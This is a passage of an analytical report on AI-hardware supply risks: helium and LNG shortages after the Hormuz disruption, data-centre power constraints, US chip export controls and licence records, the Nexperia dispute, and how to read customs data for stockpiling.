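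In November, Ras Laffan shipped about 1.4 LNG cargoes a day, about half the pre-war rate, according to Bloomberg figures in Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất*. Satellite images showed heat from 9 of the 14 production lines, which suggests Qatar was preparing to ship more. Helium will probably recover more slowly. QatarEnergy expects a lasting 14% cut in annual helium exports and has not said how badly the strikes damaged the helium equipment.

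### The March warnings and what happened

In mid-March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan had already secured its gas for March, April and half of May, although its headline said the blockade was days away from crippling Taiwan's chip industry.

Another headline, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, was based on a remark by Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant. He said that after about two weeks gas distributors might have to move their containers and approve new suppliers, which could take months. His point about logistics was sensible, and he was right that the trouble would last, but his remark did not mean that fabs would run out of helium in two weeks.

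At a trade fair in Shanghai later that month, a supply chain consultant warned that chipmakers might slow or stop production. The head of China sales at VAT, a Swiss maker of parts for chipmaking machines, said the helium shortage was already affecting the company's output, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026).

Taiwan found replacement gas quickly. By 9 March it had secured 20 of the 22 cargoes it needed for March and April (Tseng and Ko, 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*). The government planned to redirect shipments from the United States and Australia first, then swap cargoes with Japan and South Korea, and buy on the open market last (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears*). In May the ministry said that Taiwan had had no electricity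 shortages since the war began and that its gas was secure until September. Supply was still stable in late July, when the fighting spread to the Red Sea and officials brought forward their winter planning (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

The replacement gas was expensive, as Asian LNG prices had nearly tripled by late September. The Taiwanese government proposed a record supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), with nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Poorer countries were less able to outbid other buyers, and some customers in Pakistan and Bangladesh went without their Qatari deliveries.

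Helium followed a similar course. Spot prices tripled, and Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July. American exports rose by 70%, and suppliers drew on gas stored in salt caverns. As with neon in 2022, chipmakers could easily pay the higher prices. Other users fared worse. A University of Chicago laboratory, for example, was offered half the helium it had used the year before and had to choose which machines to give up. Fabs use only about a fifth of the world's helium, so even after the loss of Qatar's third of world supply, there was enough for them if they could outbid other buyers and get it delivered.

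### Whether any advanced fab cut output

No advanced fab is known to have cut output because of the gas or helium shortage. In March, TSMC said it expected no notable effect, and SK hynix said it had diverse suppliers and enough stock. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

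Companies have reasons to play down their problems, and the word "broad" does not rule out small ones. Wafer volumes are stronger evidence against a helium shortage. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt* shows the volume of 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs use, rising from about 7.8 million a month in the first quarter of 2026 to about 9 million in the third. Some of those wafers may have gone into stock, but chipmakers short of helium would be unlikely to have bought 15% more silicon.

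The clearest case of rationing at a chipmaker is at Polar, where one of three helium suppliers limited deliveries. Polar makes older kinds of chips, including parts for car engines, and still planned to double its capacity.

### Which data gave warning

The earliest useful warning came from customs data, years before the war. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied 46% of Taiwan's rare gas imports in 2021 and nearly 88% in 2025. The category includes gases other than helium, so the shares are approximate, but the increase is large. South Korea took 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, even though the neon and helium shortages of 2022 had pushed it to look for other suppliers. These figures showed that a closure of Hormuz would disrupt helium supplies to both countries at once.

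Ship tracking was the best guide to supply after the fighting began. It showed no LNG tankers leaving through Hormuz in March and about 15 in June, but it became less precise as more captains switched off their transponders to avoid attack.

China's move to build a helium reserve also hinted at its export ban. DIGITIMES reported the move in *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) on 25 June, 15 days before the ban. A government that starts to hoard a material may soon stop exporting it. Hsiao (2026) read the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risk to ease quickly (*China's temporary helium export ban*), and that reading has held up so far.

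The false alarms came from comparing stocks with total consumption, as if no new supply would arrive, and from treating price as a measure of lost output. The tripled spot price showed that helium was scarce, but it was weak evidence of trouble at fabs, which buy much of their gas on long contracts. Natural gas prices inside Taiwan, by contrast, understated the disruption. In September the state gas company, CPC, raised its price for power generators by 5.83% and left those for households and industry unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026), while world prices were heading for their highest level in more than three years.

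### The new dependence on the United States

The American share of Taiwan's noble gas imports rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, udn reported in October. The United States also became the leading source for South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

Taiwan's helium supply is less concentrated than it was. Qatar's 88% share alone contributed about 7,700 points to the HHI of Taiwan's imports, while a 60% American share contributes 3,600. Shipments from the United States don't pass through Hormuz. But all three countries now rely on the United States, so a long outage there would make them bid against each other. Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium, nearly half of the American total, and most of the state's output comes from one plant.

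The US government could also decide to keep more helium in the country. Its October listing of helium as a critical material gives producers better access to federal financing but does not restrict exports. The financing may raise output in time, but officials said limited refining capacity and slow permits were holding back expansion. American chipmakers are also growing, and a government that considers helium critical has a reason to supply them first in a severe shortage.

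Taiwan is moving the same way with natural gas. Shortly before the war, CPC signed a contract with the American exporter Cheniere for up to 1.2 million tonnes a year over about 25 years. In October it agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in a project in Alaska and to buy 6 million tonnes a year once production begins, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). Ships from Alaska can reach Taiwan directly across the Pacific, though they would still have to get past any Chinese blockade.

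### Power for data centres

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a chip shortage was no longer the company's main problem, and that some chips could end up in storage because Microsoft had nowhere to plug them in.

Nvidia now ships 1,000 or more Vera Rubin racks each month. If each rack draws 200 kW, an illustrative figure close to press estimates, a month's shipments need at least 200 MW before counting cooling, as much as a fab. A year's shipments at that rate would need 2.4 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

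The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 billion kWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use around 945 billion kWh in 2030. The world can generate that much, but getting it to particular places quickly is difficult, because companies can build a data centre in a year or two while new transmission lines in rich countries typically take four to eight years. The agency thought grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centre projects.

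**Grid queues.** Developers of new power plants and large electricity customers have to apply to the grid operator for a connection, and the operator studies whether the network can cope. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, nearly 2,300 GW of power plants and storage were waiting in American queues at the end of 2024, more than the country's entire operating generating capacity at the time. Most of these projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and drop the sites that turn out to be slow or expensive. Only about 13% of the capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024.

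Customers' requests are just as inflated. In Britain, the queue of large users grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, nearly three times the country's peak demand. A government that added up these requests would badly overestimate future consumption, for which signed contracts with large deposits are better evidence.

**Turbines.** Many American developers want gas plants, often beside the data centre to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Three companies make most of the large turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. In December 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, and it planned to raise output to 20 GW a year in mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer could wait about four years. The makers expanded cautiously because a boom in orders in the early 2000s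 collapsed and left factories idle.

**Transformers** change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power plants, the grid and data centres. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order from a special steel that few mills produce. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. It expected supply to fall 30% short of demand that year, with imports providing about 80% of the large units. A data centre with its chips, building and fuel ready can still wait more than two years for a transformer.

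Conditions vary a great deal between countries:

| Place | Situation |
|---|---|
| United States | Data centres used 4.4% of electricity in 2023; Berkeley Lab forecast 6.7% to 12% for 2028 |
| Northern Virginia | In 2024 the local utility warned that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years |
| Ireland | Data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024; new connections around Dublin had largely stopped |
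| Taiwan | Requests for 1.1 to 1.2 GW up to 2035; room for another 2 to 3 GW, by Taipower's own assessment |
| China | Added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, against about 50 GW in the United States |

China has plenty of power but too few advanced accelerators, while parts of the United States have enough chips but too little power. Chinese companies can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more electricity. American companies can send chips to whichever site has power, including sites abroad, so local shortages slow them down less than the longest queues for power suggest.

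They can also use smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries, usually at a higher cost. Some can agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand without major expansion if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25%. That is an upper bound because it ignores local transmission limits. Owners of expensive accelerators also dislike leaving them idle, but the cuts would be short, and batteries could cover some of them.

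Power shortages usually come with more warning than a chip supplier's failure. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. In December 2025, it failed for the first time to buy as much capacity as it wanted, falling 6.6 GW short for the year starting in June 2027. That gave companies about 18 months to add power supply, use less power or put their accelerators somewhere else.

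## What export control rules and licence records show in advance

Export restrictions may come without notice, whereas PJM's auction gave data centre owners about 18 months to prepare for a power shortage. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules for chips and decides who gets a licence. It can change the rules overnight, and its licence files are secret by law.

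### From rule to shipment

Most US agencies have to publish a draft rule and consider comments before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from this requirement, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. BIS often issues "interim final rules", which take effect before it collects comments.

BIS can also restrict a product by writing privately to its maker, as it did in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The public learned of those restrictions from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

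A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review the application. The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023) reported that officials approved 192 of 242 applications from early 2022, denied 19 and returned 31 without action. A licence usually lasts four years, and the exporter may ship all, some or none of the approved quantity.

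| Stage | Record | Who can see it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Speech, interview or fact sheet | Everyone | Sometimes weeks before the rule |
| Rule | Notice in the Federal Register, the official journal | Everyone | Often within three days of taking effect |
| Private restriction | Letter to one company | The company, then its investors | Within days, if the company is listed |
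| Application and decision | BIS licence file | Officials, the applicant, some members of Congress | Six months to a year later, if ever |
| Shipment | Customs declaration | Everyone, but only as totals | Weeks later |
| Violation | Settlement with BIS | Everyone | Often years later |

Section 1761(h) of the 2018 act protects licence files from disclosure. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must give them to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request, as it acknowledged in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks lists applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence among the files covered.

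Foreign governments have no right to the files, and even those members may wait a long time for them. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in December 2025 for information about AI chip sales to China. Nvidia disclosed the first approval on 25 February 2026, before the two announced that they had received any of it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats.

Committees have occasionally published licence data. Figures for November 2020 to April 2021 came out in October 2021, about six months after the period ended, and those for the first quarter of 2022 came out about eleven months after the quarter ended. Evidence of illegal shipments takes longer to emerge. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to China without licences in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

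### Which changes come with notice

Recent American decisions show a pattern:

| Change | First announced | Took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: Affiliates Rule suspended | 30 October 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Relaxed: H200 sales to China considered | 8 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 38 days |
| Relaxed: Affiliates Rule suspension extended | 24 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 46 days |
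| Tightened: Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | None |
| Tightened: remote access rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 days |
| Tightened: exemptions for foreign-owned fabs in China ended | 29 August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 124 days |

The Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Treasury secretary announced the rule's suspension in a television interview before BIS had published anything. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes the same order of events a year later.

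Politicians like to announce concessions as soon as they have agreed them. Advance notice of a restriction would encourage customers to buy early to beat the deadline, which is known as front-loading. BIS gave the foreign-owned fabs four months' notice because it wanted them to keep running. It said it would license the supplies they needed to maintain existing production, but not to expand or upgrade their technology.

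### What processing times show

BIS can also restrict trade by deciding slowly. The average application took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, according to a July letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The law requires BIS to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the senators cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. Applications involving China were already slower, taking about 77 days in the 2022 fiscal year compared with about 40 for all applications, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

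The average processing time for completed licence applications understates a backlog because it leaves out those still waiting. If BIS decided 90 applications in 40 days each and left another 10 waiting for a year, the average would still be 40 days. The number of applications pending for more than 90 days would be a better warning, but BIS doesn't regularly publish it.

Nvidia's H20 chip shows that licences can be delayed even after the government promises them. On 14 July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. About two weeks later, BIS had issued none, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said licences for billions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment were also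 delayed. BIS replied that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions.

Delays in export approvals continued into 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* gives BIS's staff turnover as 20% and cites a Bloomberg report that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself.

Slow licensing mostly hurts Chinese buyers and their American suppliers, but it could also reduce the supply of memory. Samsung and SK hynix run memory fabs in China that need American machines and parts. BIS expected the end of the fabs' exemptions to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). That is under 3% of the 37,943 applications BIS handled in fiscal year 2023, but a few late approvals for spare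 parts could stop a production line and worsen the memory shortage.

### 879,868 chips, approved but not shipped

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell China the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar accelerators. It would judge each application separately if the seller showed that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

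Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the resulting licence records on 19 November, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The tables were dated 11 May, so they were 192 days old. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese firms, and BIS had approved 879,868 in 21 applications, according to Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026):

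879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 = 25.5%

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the largest buyers and noted that the tables marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". Grouped by parent company, its figures are:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
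| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

Quartz (2026) reported that each approved company could buy at most 75,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each got twice that because AMD's licences named their subsidiaries. Anyone using licence records to see who is getting chips has to first find out who owns the companies named.

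The approvals predicted shipments very poorly. By mid-May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received a chip, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Beijing had told them to wait. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that China's government wanted its companies to invest in domestic chips instead. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping them.

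In 2021, Congress published approvals worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* quoted the Commerce Department as warning that exporters use only about half of all licences. At that rate, China would have received about 440,000 of the newly approved chips. The estimate fails because a US licence removes only US restrictions, and in this case the Chinese government was also an obstacle.

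Delivering all the approved chips might have barely reduced supply to other customers. At least 300,000 of them were AMD's, so Nvidia's share was at most about 580,000, fewer than the 700,000 H200s it reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, argued in a January letter that the memory shortage should limit approvals, because a seller would struggle to certify that its exports did not reduce American supply (Bloomberg Government, *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). BIS evidently did not treat the shortage as a reason to refuse every application.

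The refusals may have been more informative. Head Topics reports that BIS turned down applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In November BIS imposed new licence requirements on all three countries. An official who saw the refusals at the time could have guessed where the next restrictions would fall, but the public didn't get the licence records until the day those restrictions took effect.

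### The November 2026 rule

BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best accelerators could therefore rent access to them in another country.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than a certain amount of computing power. Companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes count too. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations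 a second, so:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 per chip  
12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

That is a small cluster by current standards. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive may also need authorisation (National Law Review, 2026).

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned users in those countries are exempt if the monthly reporting requirements are met. The reports list the chip model, quantity, buyer and destination, and are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS will learn about these shipments from the reports much sooner than anyone outside the US government can from licence records. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a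 licence unless they involve only preapproved organisations.

The new rule also adds restrictions based on who designed the chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a fab or packaging firm has to presume that certain advanced logic chips are meant for data centres and need a licence. It had three ways to overcome that presumption, some of which relied on a manufacturer's statement about the finished chip. The new rule removes two of them for designers from China, the five newly restricted countries and some others. For these designers' chips, the firm can generally overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets BIS's criteria for an "authorized" one.

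| Who is affected | Likely disruption |
|---|---|
| TSMC and Samsung's foundry | Delayed or lost orders from Chinese designers |
| Packaging and test firms | Extra checks on each designer's location and parent company |
| Israeli designers without BIS approval | Fabs need a licence to deliver their advanced chips |
| Data centres in the five countries | Slower deliveries and fewer Chinese tenants |
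| Server assemblers in Southeast Asia | Some extra paperwork, but an exception for manufacturing remains |

The first effects came quickly. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. PolicyRisk reports that the US government added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November.

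These measures should only slightly reduce the world's output of accelerators. TSMC can eventually reallocate a Chinese designer's wafers to other customers, and another company can rent the chips that Moonshot gave up. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon may find capacity slightly easier to get. The rule would threaten supply more if China responded by withholding materials.

### Dates and bills to watch

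| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the November rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres need licences to keep serving Chinese companies above the limit |

The January expiry matters most. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that BIS can reinstate the rule without further notice. The comment deadline is less useful as a warning, because the November rule is already in force and BIS need not change it. The comments themselves may be more helpful, since companies often use them to explain which supplies a rule would interrupt.

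Several bills in Congress would go further. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries of concern, require licences for less powerful ones and let Congress block a licence, according to Roll Call (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, but it had not become law by late November. In June, Mast also proposed adding a licence requirement to a larger bill in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

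The MATCH Act matters more for the supply of manufacturing equipment. It would stop ASML from servicing some machines at five Chinese chipmakers. ASML would lose revenue, and the chipmakers' output could fall as their machines wore out. The act would also give China a new reason to retaliate against the Netherlands.

A bill from Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa would direct BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days and report more to Congress (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill would shorten processing times and make them a better indicator.

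A lopsided committee vote is weak evidence that a restriction will become law, though it does show that many politicians want one. The 2026 defence law originally included a provision that would have required chip companies to serve American customers first. Nvidia opposed the provision, and Congress dropped it despite support in both parties.

### Nexperia and the speed of a chain reaction

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple transistors and diodes, many of them for cars. It fabricates wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule restricted exports to Nexperia too.

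| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | The Affiliates Rule takes effect | 0 |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes power to block Nexperia's major decisions | 1 |
| 4 October | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | 5 |
| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public | 13 |
| 14 October | Nexperia discloses the Chinese ban | 15 |
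| 28 October | Honda stops a car plant in Mexico for lack of chips | 29 |
| 30 October | The United States announces that it will suspend the rule | 31 |
| 10 November | BIS formally suspends it | 42 |

The Honda plant stopped 24 days after China's ban and 14 days after Nexperia disclosed it, so carmakers that watched only public announcements lost ten days in which they could have looked for other suppliers. The original American rule did little of the direct damage. BIS had issued a temporary licence that allowed some of the affected transactions, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Car production stopped because China held back chips that Nexperia had packaged or would have packaged there.

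The one-day gap between the American rule and the Dutch order doesn't prove that one caused the other. The Dutch government said it acted because of serious management failings, not American pressure. But court documents showed that US officials had told Dutch officials in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to be replaced for the company to get an exemption. That warning came months before the order but was not public at the time.

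Nexperia's parts are a useful example for AI hardware even though they are not AI chips. Most cost a few cents, but server boards need cheap transistors and diodes too. A government could have identified the risk in advance, though not the date, because it was public that Nexperia had a blacklisted owner, did a large share of its packaging in one country, and had customers that would need time to approve a replacement.

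### Do controls protect supply or provoke retaliation?

Supporters of the controls say they work. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory had kept Chinese firms from making AI chips at scale, and that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power. It cited a report that China's shortage was so severe that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei. When accelerators are scarce, chips that cannot be sold to China can go to other buyers.

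Critics reply that restrictions push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and encourage China to withhold supplies that chipmakers need. Stein warned in 2025 that Chinese companies were already making deals elsewhere while American exporters waited for licences. In October 2025, soon after the Affiliates Rule, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Each country then suspended its measure in exchange for the other doing the same. The threat of rare earth controls may also have discouraged later American restrictions. Meeks's office cited reports in February that the administration had paused several security measures against China (the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers* (2026)).

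China does not automatically retaliate against new export controls. Days after the November 2026 rule took effect, it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it also threatened countermeasures, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Both governments had a reason to wait because another summit was due in December. US concessions don't guarantee Chinese cooperation either, since China kept its companies from buying H200s after the United States had agreed to sell them.

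Both sides are partly right because they are mostly discussing different goods. Controls can leave more finished accelerators for American buyers but also increase the risk to supplies of the materials and simple parts that accelerators depend on. Allies may face that risk without getting more accelerators. European carmakers gained nothing from the Affiliates Rule, and the Netherlands was at the centre of the dispute that followed.

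### Ranking the signals

The ranking below puts reliability first and uses lead time to separate signals of similar quality.

| Rank | Signal | Lead time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compliance and expiry dates in published rules | Weeks to months | High for the date, but governments often extend deadlines |
| 2 | Leaders' announcements of relaxations | 11 to 46 days in the recent cases | High for the rule, low for the resulting trade |
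| 3 | Company filings about private restrictions | Days to weeks before sales figures change | High, but only listed companies have to file |
| 4 | Refusals grouped by destination | Possibly months | Promising, but confidential and based on one case |
| 5 | Processing times | Months | Moderate; averages appear late and leave out stalled applications |
| 6 | Bills in Congress | Months to years | Low; many never become law |
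| 7 | Published approval counts | Usually none, because they appear at least six months late | Low for shipments |

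## What customs records show: stockpiling, withheld supply and rerouting

Customs records count goods that have crossed a border, whereas a licence only allows a shipment that may never happen, as the H200 approvals showed. The totals are public within a few weeks. Analysts check them for signs that buyers are stocking up before a restriction, governments are holding back supplies, or goods are passing through a third country to get around a ban. The records are easy to misread, mainly because they group AI parts with ordinary goods.

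### How to read a trade figure

Exporters and importers declare a product code, a value, a weight or number of items, and the other country involved. Customs offices add up the declarations each month. Most countries use the same first six digits of the code and add their own digits for finer categories.

| Goods | Shared code | What else falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | 8486.20 | Every kind of fabrication tool, from furnaces to lithography machines |
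| HBM | 8542.32 | Memory chips for phones, PCs and everything else |
| Accelerator chips | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, PCs and cars |
| AI servers | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and many desktop computers |
| Gallium metal | 8112.92 | Germanium, indium and several other metals |

The longer national codes distinguish some metals and machines more precisely. The American code 8112.92.1000 covers only gallium metal, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). China counts lithography machines separately from etching machines, though it doesn't separate the best immersion models from older ones.

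Analysts have to use a proxy to track HBM exports. The Korean data firm Aicel tracks exports of multi-chip packages from Icheon and Cheongju, where SK hynix has its main plants. Chiang and Strom (2025), in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, reported that these exports fell 29.8% between December 2024 and January 2025. After adjusting for working days, the fall was 19.3%, so about a third of the drop occurred because January had fewer working days.

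Some customs codes are too broad to be much use for tracking a single material. In September 2023 China exported 1,420 tonnes under a code that combines germanium oxides with zirconium dioxide, a common ceramic ingredient, and Reuters could not tell whether the total included any germanium. S&P Global estimates world germanium demand at about 343 tonnes a year, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), so nearly all of that month's exports must have been zirconium dioxide.

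Value can mislead when prices are changing quickly. China's chip exports in October 2026 were worth 137.1% more than a year earlier, but 张 (2026), in *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行*, cited an estimate that their prices had risen 143%. The change in quantity was therefore:

(1 + 1.371) ÷ (1 + 1.43) − 1 = −2.4%

China shipped slightly fewer chips but earned more than twice as much from them. Its rare earth exports also rose in value (by 46.4%) and fell in weight (by 8.7%) in the first ten months of 2026, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc* (2026), so their average price per kilogram rose about 60%.

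Item counts can also mislead, because they don't distinguish cheap models from expensive ones. In 2023 China imported 12% fewer machines in its main lithography category than in 2022 but paid 2.8 times as much, because it bought more of the expensive models.

China publishes headline customs totals in the second week of the following month and the breakdown by country around the 20th. Zhou (2026), in *China's rare-earth product exports fall as tensions with Japan draw focus*, reported the December rare earth total on 18 January and expected the details two days later. On this schedule, goods that leave on the first day of a month appear in the country breakdown about seven weeks later, and goods that leave on the last day about three weeks later. January and February figures usually come out together in March, so changes take longest to notice at the start of the year. South Korea publishes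 partial export totals before the month has ended.

### Lithography machines before the Dutch controls

The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to join the American controls on chipmaking machines. In June it announced that ASML would need a licence to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from 1 September. Existing licences let the company keep shipping some of them to China until the end of the year.

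| Period | China's imports of Dutch lithography machines |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 78 machines |
| July 2023 | $626 million, nearly eight times the value a year earlier |
| October 2023 | 21 machines, $672.5 million |
| November 2023 | 16 machines, $762.7 million |
| All of 2023 | 176 machines |
| January–February 2024 | 32 machines |

The annual counts come from Hsiao (2024), in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, and the July value from Shen (2023), in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged*. The autumn figures come from the South China Morning Post's *China’s imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. China bought 98 more machines in 2023 than in 2022, which brought the 2023 total to about 15 months' worth of purchases at the 2022 rate. The average price, calculated by dividing value by quantity, rose from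 $32 million in October to $48 million in November. This showed that China was buying more advanced machines, even though the customs code doesn't distinguish them.

In South China Morning Post's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir described the surge in imports as a rush to buy before export controls took effect. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a technology analyst, was less sure. He noted in TechNode's *China’s chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023) that ASML needed about 18 months to deliver a machine. So by mid-2022, before the Dutch had agreed to any new controls, Chinese chipmakers must already have ordered the machines that arrived in late 2023.

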